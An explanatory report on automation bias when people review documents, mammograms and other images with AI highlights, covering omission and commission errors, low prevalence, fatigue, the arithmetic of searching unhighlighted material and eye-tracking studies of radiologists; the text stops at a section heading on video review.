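# Automation bias in AI-highlighted review: how reviewers miss unhighlighted material, and what fatigue does

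## What AI-highlighted review is and which errors occur in it

In AI-highlighted review, a person searches documents, images or recordings while an AI marks the places it rates as important. For example, a reviewer has a 400-page file and must determine whether a company knew about a defect before a certain date. The AI marks 30 passages. The reviewer reads all 30 carefully, reads the text around a few of them, skims the rest and reports that the file contains no proof that the company knew. The proof is a sentence on page 212, in an unmarked email that is mostly about something else. The AI had rated the sentence as unimportant, and the reviewer skimmed past it without deciding to.

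Without the AI, the reviewer might have read page 212 like any other page, or might have been so tired by then that they missed it anyway. Whether highlights help or harm depends on which is more likely, and that varies with the material, the AI and how people search.

In AI-highlighted review, an AI marks part of the material and a person is responsible for all of it. The mark, or highlight, may be a box, an underline, a coloured passage, a flagged frame or a prompt. Many trades use this kind of review. A lawyer searches contracts for a clause on change of ownership, with candidate passages in yellow. A radiologist checks a mammogram for a tumour, with software-drawn boxes around suspicious spots. A police analyst searches eleven hours of camera footage for a weapon, with a strip of flagged frames under the picture. The clause, the tumour and the weapon are the targets. The reviewer can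 still look at everything the AI left unmarked, unlike in filtering, where software removes items and nobody looks at them again.

### The errors

The definitions of the two kinds of error that matter here, omission and commission, come from research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. For highlights, these errors can be arranged in a table with four cells.

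| | The AI highlights it | The AI does not highlight it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Correct highlight. The reviewer still has to recognise the target and can wrongly dismiss it. | AI miss. If the reviewer passes over the target because nothing pointed to it, that is an omission error. |
| No target | False highlight. If the reviewer accepts it as a target, that is a commission error. | Correctly unmarked. There is nothing to find, though the reviewer can still raise a false alarm. |

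The rest of this report is mainly about AI misses. A reviewer sees a false highlight and can reject it, but can find a target the AI missed only by searching for it unaided.

A miss counts as an omission error only if the reviewer overlooked the target because the AI did not highlight it. People also overlook things without AI, so a target that both the AI and the reviewer missed does not prove that the highlights misled the reviewer. Showing that requires a comparison with unaided review, in which a person does the same task without highlights.

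Such comparisons use three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a searcher finds, specificity is the share of target-free items that the searcher correctly passes, and prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. For example, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 1,069,566 women in English breast screening. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 received a diagnosis within three years after symptoms appeared. Counting all of those later cancers as missed, though some may not have been visible at screening, gives a prevalence of about 1% and a sensitivity of about 81%. The specificity of individual readers ranged from roughly 95% to 96.5%.

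Because cancer is rare, even a reader this accurate recalls more women without cancer than with it. Among 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and a reader with 81% sensitivity finds eight of them. At 96% specificity, the same reader also recalls about 40 women who don't have cancer. An AI with those figures would produce five false highlights for every correct one and leave two in ten cancers unmarked.

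### Why searching is hard without any AI

Sharp vision covers only a small patch at the centre of gaze, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. People therefore inspect an image by moving their eyes from spot to spot, and can skip whole regions without noticing. They also read text one part at a time, so the 400-page file takes more than thirteen hours at two minutes a page. Mammograms are read faster, which brings a different strain. The trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes readers working through batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms at about two women a minute, typically without a break.

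Most items under review contain no target, and this low prevalence by itself makes people miss a larger share of the targets that do appear. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite laboratory work in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters made targets rarer and changed nothing else. Training does not remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

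It is less clear why this happens. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that searchers became much more reluctant to answer "present" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. (Vision researchers also use "sensitivity", or d′, for this ability, which differs from the share of targets found.) The reluctance was stronger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for jobs in which reviewers seldom learn of their mistakes. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can result from selective publication.

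Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose a more ordinary explanation, mind wandering. Their 60 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. After one in four trials, they had to say whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed rare targets more often, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. These participants received no feedback on their answers, the condition in which Caruso and colleagues found the weaker shift towards "absent", so the two explanations may apply to different circumstances. Someone reviewing a long file also gets no feedback on what they missed, so their situation looks more like this experiment.

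Another hazard is satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss further targets in an image after finding a first one. Radiologists named it for the obvious explanation, that people stop looking once they have found something. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, describe the same effect in laboratory searches, where it is called “subsequent search misses”, a name that doesn't assume this explanation.

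The neutral name was prudent because tests of early stopping had given mixed results. In one experiment with chest radiographs, readers made the extra misses but did not spend less total time inspecting the images. The latest evidence favours early stopping as the explanation. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in pictures of forests and gave lay people and radiologists an average of 30 seconds a picture. Both groups missed more of the hard-to-see faces when the picture also contained an easy one, and the effect was largest in those who stopped searching soonest after the first find. A reviewer who opens a file with 30 highlights has, in a sense, already made 30 finds before starting to search.

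The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a person spends longer on a monitoring or search task. The idea goes back to radar operators in the Second World War, who began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Mackworth later had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours, waiting for it to jump two positions instead of one, and their performance also fell after half an hour.

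It is doubtful how far this carries over to expert review. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) studied 360 breast-screening readers who set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Over as many as 200 women's mammograms in a row, the readers found a steady share of cancers and recalled fewer healthy women. The disagreement is partly about how to define a vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) defined it as either a decrease in sensitivity or an increase in specificity, and the screening readers did show one by that definition. For anyone responsible for a review, the concern is a loss of sensitivity, which these readers did not show.

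### Four things people call fatigue

"The reviewer was tired" can describe at least four conditions, which need not occur together. Time-on-task fatigue is the decline that comes from doing one task for long without a break, and it can set in even in the morning after a good night's sleep. Sleep loss is fatigue from long hours awake, and working at night often makes it worse. Time of day has a separate effect, because the body clock lowers alertness in the early hours of the morning even in people who have slept. High workload, meaning too many demands at once, is a property of the job more than a state of the person, though people commonly call it being tired.

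A radiologist ten minutes into a session at four in the morning, after twenty hours awake, is tired from sleep loss and the time of day, but hardly from time on task. A rested lawyer in the third hour of an unbroken session is tired from time on task instead. Evidence about one kind of fatigue is of little use for predicting the effects of the other. The screening data above concern only time on task.

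Workload is the factor most clearly shown to increase reliance on automation. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that earlier reviews named cognitive overload as the biggest obstacle to checking whether an automated system is right, and that people place more undue trust in a system when it is harder to check. People short of sleep, by contrast, may check an aid more than rested people do.

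### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happened to pilots' attention as computers took over the monitoring of aircraft. They gave the name automation bias to the tendency to use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" (a mental shortcut) for vigilant information seeking and processing. A pilot with this bias waits for the computer to signal a problem instead of scanning the instruments.

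The first experiment in Skitka's report to NASA tested whether such omissions go beyond ordinary inattention. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another six.

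Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so the events' difficulty can hardly explain the difference. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They responded correctly to about eleven more events where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. An aid can therefore cause omission errors and still help on balance, as this one did. Checking was also easier for these students than it is for someone reviewing a 400-page file, because they only had to glance at another part of the screen rather than read for hours.

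Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Someone who seldom checks an excellent system may therefore be using their time sensibly. Skitka's students suggest that complacency need not come from excessive faith in the system. They relied on the aid to find events for them, even though they believed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

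Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. According to Romeo and Conti, Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that both arise from shared processes of attention and decision, while Wickens and colleagues stressed in 2015 that they have different causes. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. It helps in practice to separate how much a reviewer checks (complacency) from what the reviewer uses instead of checking (automation bias).

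Nearly all of this early work predates modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that automation bias persists with the new tools. It cites evidence from highly automated tasks and from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

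As the report describes it, that experiment involved correcting something the AI had already put forward, so it is closer to the false highlight than to the AI miss. Bengio and colleagues write that people overlook what a system fails to flag, but they cite evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that used non-AI automation.

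## Why people search less outside the highlighted areas

Highlights can reduce searching elsewhere in several ways. A mark attracts the eye, and finding something gives the reviewer a reason to stop. An unmarked page looks as if the AI has cleared it, and reading it anyway uses up time the AI was meant to save. Reviewers may also feel that the AI shares the responsibility. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others, and searching less is partly sensible.

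### The mark attracts the eye

A highlight usually sits on the thing it marks, which makes it hard to ignore. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, explain that people respond faster to a cue at an object's location, such as a flash beside it, than to a cue they have to interpret, such as a picture of the object. But the flash can also capture the attention of someone looking for something else.

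In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe recorded people's eye movements as they searched images with and without marks from an artificial computer-aided detection (CAD) system. CAD is radiology's older name for software that marks suspicious spots. According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, people with marks spent much more time on the marked areas and less time searching elsewhere. Drew told the site that the gain on marked targets roughly equalled the loss on unmarked ones. The team had designed the system to match a good commercial one.

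Eye movements show where people looked less, but not why. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* quotes the researchers' view that CAD can "engender a sense of certainty". That certainty about the unmarked areas is different from the marks drawing the eye, and the two probably work together.

Highlighting can make a review take longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study in which readers looked for polyps in CT scans of the colon. When the scans were marked, readers looked at the polyps sooner but spent more time on the scans. They may have spent the extra time examining the marks, so a longer reading time doesn't prove that a reader searched the unmarked areas properly.

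A military simulation offers a stricter test, because its most important target was never cued. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, seated 16 people, half of them Army personnel, in a room whose walls displayed hilly terrain with hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of these targets, an arrow showed the direction and became a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. About one trial in ten also contained a nuclear device, which the arrow never pointed to. Participants knew that reporting the device took precedence over everything else.

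The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device. The device always appeared with an ordinary target, which was sometimes marked by an arrow and sometimes not, so the comparison separates the effect of the cue from the effect of having two things to find. Even when people were told which targets mattered most, they detected the expected targets more often than the rare device. They noticed the device more often when the lock-on symbol lay over the target itself than when it stayed in the centre of the display, so how often people miss the device depends partly on how designers draw the cue.

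*Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh et al., 1999) reports two experiments on the same question. Warden and colleagues cite two more military studies, from 2001 and 2003, in which augmented-reality cues again led people to detect fewer uncued, high-priority threats.

### A find ends the search

Yeh and colleagues let participants report only one object per trial. Participants could therefore report a tank marked by an arrow and stop searching before they reached the device, so some of the misses may come from stopping early rather than from attention staying fixed on the cue.

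Hollingworth and colleagues' forest pictures better separate early stopping from the effect of highlights. Nothing in the pictures pointed to the easy face, yet people still missed the harder ones because they stopped early. Early stopping therefore doesn't require highlights, but highlights make it more likely because they help reviewers find something while most of the material is still unread.

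Whether it is a mistake to stop after the first find depends on what the reviewer needs to know. A lawyer who needs one email to prove that a company knew about a defect can stop after finding it, but a radiologist who finds one tumour has to keep looking, because a second may change the treatment.

### A missing mark looks like "clear"

The students in Skitka's study often missed events that their aid did not announce, as if the lack of an alert meant that nothing had happened. Later studies with images had similar results. Romeo and Conti report that Matzen and colleagues (2024) ran five visual detection studies, with 1,435 participants in total, and found that people had more trouble noticing targets the AI had missed than noticing its false alarms. Romeo and Conti also review a mammography study in which experienced radiologists accepted fewer wrong suggestions than novices did, but omission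 errors were similar at every level of experience.

These results could still come from people never looking at the target, but one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* is harder to explain that way. People who had found a cancer were more likely to call it benign when the software had marked the wrong place. They had already searched successfully, so the misplaced mark must have affected their judgement. The same laboratory has found this effect in some experiments but not in others, so it is plausible but not established.

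People who treat a missing mark as evidence are not being foolish. It is evidence, and its strength is easy to calculate.

### How much less searching is reasonable

Take 100,000 items, of which 1% contain a target, and an AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Highlighted | Unhighlighted | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a target | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Contain no target | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
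| Chance of a target | 1 in 12 | about 1 in 890 | 1 in 100 |

If *p* is the prevalence, *s* the AI's sensitivity and *c* its specificity, the chance that an unhighlighted item contains a target is *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*]. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, that is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.891), or about 1 in 890. Before the AI ran, the chance was 1 in 100 for every item, so a target is about nine times less likely in an item the AI leaves unhighlighted. A reviewer who spends the same effort on every item is ignoring useful information.

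The chance that the AI missed something in an unhighlighted item depends heavily on its sensitivity. At 99% sensitivity the chance falls to about 1 in 8,900, and at 50% it is about 1 in 180, not much better than having no AI. Specificity matters far less. Raising it from 90% to 99% only lowers the chance from 1 in 890 to 1 in 980. If the vendor measured sensitivity on easier material, the chance of a miss can therefore be several times higher than a reviewer who relies on that figure expects.

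Reading another page is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding a target, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose a page takes two minutes, the reviewer costs $60 an hour, and the reviewer recognises every target they read. Each page then costs $2. Without an AI, if one page in 100 contains a target, reading is worthwhile when a target is worth more than $200. If only about one in 900 unhighlighted pages contains a target, the threshold for those pages rises to about $1,800.

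If a target is worth $1,000, the reviewer should read every page when working unaided but skip the unhighlighted pages when the AI has marked the file. Skipping them is the right decision even though it misses one target in ten. If the target is an email worth $50,000 in a lawsuit, each unhighlighted page has an expected value of about $56 and costs $2 to read, so the reviewer should read them all, despite the ninefold drop in the chance that each contains a target.

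In practice, reviewers can also read faster. Suppose that every 30 seconds on a page uncovers half of whatever the reader has not yet noticed. Each further 30 seconds then finds half as much as the last. Dividing the chance of a target by nine has the same effect as a little over three halvings, so the reader should stop about 95 seconds earlier. Someone who would rightly spend four minutes on a page without an AI should spend almost two and a half on it if the AI leaves it unmarked. Each doubling of the target's value adds 30 seconds. The 30 seconds is invented, but wherever returns diminish like this, a ninefold drop in probability does not justify a ninefold drop in effort.

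Reviewers show automation bias only if they search unhighlighted material less than the lower chance of finding a target there warrants, or if they give up on it even though a miss would be serious enough to justify searching. Few studies of highlights distinguish this bias from good judgement. A finding that people looked less at unmarked areas could reflect either, and readers can't tell which without knowing how much the missed targets mattered.

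People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. If 1 in 100 pages contains a target and an AI highlights 90% of the targets, only 1 in 890 of the remaining pages contains one. Reviewers may therefore find a smaller share of the targets in the unhighlighted pages than they would have found without the AI, even if they spend the right amount of time on those pages.

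### Checking for an AI miss takes a full search

People tend to over-trust a system that is hard to check. In a 2017 review that Romeo and Conti summarise, Lyell and Coiera call this difficulty verification complexity. Omissions are much harder to check for than wrong highlights, because a reviewer can check a highlight by looking at one known place but has to search everything else to find out whether the AI missed anything.

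In a simple model by Warden and colleagues, searching without a cue takes *a* + *nT*/2, where *n* is the number of other objects, *T* is the time needed to inspect and reject one, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. *nT* is halved because people find the target halfway through on average. A correct cue reduces the time to *a* + *T*. The researchers estimated *T* at about 0.4 seconds in a room with 48 objects, so a perfect cue would save roughly nine seconds.

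Searching for an AI miss takes longer than either case, because there is usually nothing to find. Someone who finds no target can't stop halfway and has to reject every object, which takes *nT*, or about 19 seconds in the same room. In the 400-page file with 30 highlighted pages, at two minutes a page, the highlighted pages take an hour and the other 370 take more than twelve, so checking the AI completely means reviewing the whole file by hand.

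Reviewers may not know how much they have checked. People often look at the same items several times before finding a simple target, according to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*. The paper also cites an experiment in which people studied a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where they had looked. They did no better than when they were guessing. A reviewer who feels they have covered a page is relying on the same poor memory.

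In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether harder checks get less attention. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnose its faults. Three-quarters of the students had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis, which they could check by opening two to four readings. For the most complex faults, they also had to change a setting and see what happened. The researchers explicitly warned the students to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair.

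The students carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the hardest. The decline is real but small, and these checks took only a few mouse clicks, far less work than reading 370 pages. As the session went on, the students also saved effort sensibly by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while continuing to open the essential ones at the same rate.

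In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong, but making the task more complex had no effect on either problem. This result goes against Lyell and Coiera's principle but does not refute it, because a complex task does not necessarily make the software hard to check. It does mean that the principle should not be treated as a rule that harder work always produces more bias.

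### People also skip checks that take one look

The search experiment by Warden and colleagues shows that people often don't check even the highlights properly, so effort can't be the whole explanation. The 56 participants, from an introductory psychology course, wore a headset that added computer images to their view of the real room. They studied a picture of a small toy-block model for five seconds and then had to find that model among 48. Each person searched without help and with three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with its position marked, and an icon that kept its picture in view.

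For half of the participants, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials, where the target was absent and the cue marked a lookalike. These participants knew that the cues might be unreliable and that they could answer "not present".

| | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |

Without any cue, people were right about 65% of the time. They were fastest and most accurate with a correct arrow, but when the arrow was wrong, they nearly always chose the lookalike. They did about as badly with a wrong map. People took longer to respond when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so some probably had doubts and followed it anyway.

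The researchers attribute the difference to how people confirmed what they had found. With the icon, people could compare the object in front of them with a picture, whereas with the arrow they had to compare it with a fading memory, and the arrow had already pointed to an answer. On these figures, overall accuracy is still higher with the arrow, at about 76% against 74% for the icon. The icon would give higher accuracy if cues were wrong on more than about 23% of trials, assuming that people still trusted them just as much.

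These are commission errors, so the experiment does not measure how many targets people overlook elsewhere. It is relevant to AI misses because it shows how little people check even when checking is quick and they know the aid can fail. Searching all the unmarked material takes much more effort.

### Whether people feel less responsible

People often put less effort into a task when others share it, and several researchers have suggested that sharing a task with an AI can have the same effect. This explanation has the least experimental support. In *Check the box!*, 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. The researchers told one group that the system could make errors, told another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a control group neither message. In the first task, the control group clicked an average of 12.5 times on the dashboard's second-level detail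 pages, the responsibility group 14.5 times and the group warned about errors 22.1 times. Romeo and Conti report that only the warning about errors had a significant effect on checking.

They conclude from this and from earlier work that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. Bengio and colleagues, however, list accountability among the factors that affect the size of the bias. Both views could be right if a sentence in the instructions is not enough to make people feel accountable. The dashboard experiment cannot show whether reviewers would search more if, for example, a named person had to answer for each missed target. It also had participants judge recommendations instead of searching for unmarked items.

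### Attention, judgement and what people already believe

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey proposed an explanation that connects several of these causes. They suggested that people who use automation shift their attention from the underlying information to other things, then make errors because they never take in the information that would have contradicted the system. Parasuraman and Manzey think complacency and automation bias both involve this shift of attention.

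Earlier experiments with the space-capsule simulation fit this well. Manzey and colleagues recount that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The problem was worse among people who had never seen the aid fail during training.

In the 2012 experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. But 11 of the 18 who went wrong had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed it. Both groups had worked at the same pace until the readings contradicted the aid, and then only the students who noticed the mistake slowed down.

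Manzey and colleagues therefore distinguish between failing to check, noticing a contradiction but dismissing it, and looking at the information without taking it in. The last is a serious problem for anyone supervising a review, because those 11 students would appear to have checked in a log of opened pages, or even in a record of eye movements.

Romeo and Conti argue that attention is only part of the explanation. Their review of 35 studies also identifies causes in judgement, such as the tendency to save mental effort and to favour information that confirms existing beliefs. Knowledge of AI also seems to matter. In a study of 9,000 people by Horowitz and Kahn, those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, those with very little tended to avoid it, and those with the most used it appropriately.

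Three of the studies Romeo and Conti reviewed found no automation bias. Participants followed advice that matched their existing opinion and resisted advice that did not. Romeo and Conti argue that this doesn't account for people who distrust an AI but follow its wrong advice anyway, as radiologists did in another of the studies. The disagreement matters less when the AI misses something, because most reviewers of rare targets already expect any given page to contain no target. An unmarked page matches that expectation, so even reviewers who would question a highlight have no reason to question it.

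## What highlights do to the review of images and video

Researchers can directly measure the harm an AI miss does in breast screening by having the same readers judge the same mammograms with and without highlights. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did this with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged mammograms from 60 women without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, which outlined every region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. An eye tracker recorded their gaze.

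### When the AI missed the cancer

The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI had got wrong. It had highlighted the tumour in 26 of the 40 women with cancer and missed it in the other 14. It had also added false highlights for 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found ten without the AI (71% sensitivity) but only five or six with it (39%).

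More surprisingly, readers recalled fewer healthy women when the AI wrongly highlighted their mammograms. In the 14 women with these false highlights, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Their mammograms must have looked suspicious anyway, since the median reader recalled 11 of the 14 without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, in which the AI outlined three regions and scored two of them 35 and the third 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers, if they could see them.

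Both changes could also have happened because readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Everyone read without the AI first, so the design can't separate this shift from the effect of the AI. Randomizing the order or adding a comparison group that read twice without AI would have separated the two. Still, the shift would have to be large to lose four or five cancers out of ten, so the AI is the more likely cause.

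The readers' gaze changed much less than their answers. On the AI misses, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. This 6% drop can hardly explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found unaided, unless the lost fixation was usually the one that would have landed on the cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) nevertheless quotes the researchers' view that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

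Many readers probably looked at or near the tumour and decided it was not cancer. This also happens without AI. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* attributes some missed screening cancers to faulty searching and others to readers who noticed the abnormality and dismissed it. The rate of fixations is also a crude measure, because the same rate can come from fixations spread across the breast or clustered on one highlight.

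Accounts of the study differ on which cases showed another gaze result, a drop in average fixation length from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the drop for cancers the AI missed, which would suggest that readers hurried past them. The researchers' abstract, which is the more reliable source, reports it for cases with false highlights, and Hall quotes their explanation that readers gave false highlights "a quicker, more superficial review". Hall also quotes them as saying that gaze changed only where the AI was wrong.

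The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, and it applies to one product. The readers were also new to working with AI, as Hall notes. Unlike in ordinary screening, two-thirds of the women had cancer, and the AI was wrong about 28 of the 60. Readers who notice that an AI often errs should trust it less, so the loss on each AI miss could be larger in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on the study, worries that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes it worse.

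Taib and colleagues want AI makers to concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false highlights. They also don't want the number of highlights to rise, because the median reading took 25 seconds with none and 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict unless the AI becomes more accurate, because lowering a given AI's threshold catches more cancers but also adds highlights.

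### When a narrower search finds more

A year earlier, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* that radiologists did better with AI while looking at less of the breast. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, both with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
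|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the tumour | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area under the curve improved clearly, but the rise in sensitivity narrowly missed statistical significance, and the differences in specificity and reading time could easily have been due to chance.

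Without the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered only about a ninth of the breast, so low coverage alone is not a sign of carelessness. With the AI, coverage fell by a seventh of that, and the radiologists spent more time looking at real tumours. A reviewer who knows that unhighlighted areas are less likely to contain cancer should shift attention in roughly this way.

Both studies can be right, because Gommers and colleagues averaged over all the cancers, while Taib and colleagues reported separately on those the AI had missed. If an AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those, as Taib's readers did, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. If the highlights also raise sensitivity by just under ten points on the other nine-tenths, the net gain is 5.5 points, the rise Gommers and colleagues observed. Readers would then find more cancers in total but miss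 many more of those without a highlight.

The AI in the earlier study was also very good. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who points out that the AI did better alone than the radiologists did with its help. The radiologists would have done better if they had trusted it more.

The timing of the highlights may matter too. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, explains that the radiologists in Gommers's study saw an overall risk category for each woman but had to click a button to display the marks. The researchers think the radiologists searched as usual before turning to the marks, which would explain why they reached the tumour no sooner with the AI than without it. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when they searched each mammogram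 before seeing the marks.

An overall risk category can influence readers even before any marks appear. In a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says a low score probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. This reassurance saves time when the score is right but could produce the losses in Taib's study when it is wrong.

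Highlights do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that supposedly came from an AI. They knew the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Where a box correctly marked a lung nodule or mass, they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

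Twelve X-rays contained a nodule or mass but no box. In the session with boxes, two of the radiologists found slightly more of these than they did unaided (eight instead of seven, and seven instead of five). The third found two instead of eight. This radiologist agreed with the boxes on 95% of all the X-rays. On X-rays with correct boxes, this radiologist took about five seconds each, while the others took 13 to 15. The sample is too small to prove much, but a team's average can hide one reviewer who depends heavily on the AI.

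### Older prompts and wrong ratings

Computer prompts in mammography, and worries about them, long predate these products. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers did worse on cancers the software had failed to mark. American clinics still widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit. Lehman and colleagues published one such study in 2015.

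Results with newer products in routine use are mixed. Allegretto reported in AuntMinnie in 2026 that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant change in cancer detection or recalls when single readers used an AI tool, but that AI reduced radiologists' workload in MASAI, a large screening trial.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment on commission errors by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

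| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are large, but they come from a simulated AI whose suggestions were wrong on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Every mammogram also came with a rating, so the experiment can't show whether radiologists search less where an AI has marked nothing.

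Experience seems to protect readers better against false highlights than against AI misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. On scans with false highlights, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI. Taib's experienced readers also resisted false highlights, but they missed almost half of the cancers that the AI missed. This fits the earlier mammography study, in which readers at every level of experience made omission errors about equally often.

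An AI can cause commission errors even when it improves the work overall. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Aubreville (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but the automation-bias rate, which measures how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, was 7%.

### Watching only the frames an AI selects

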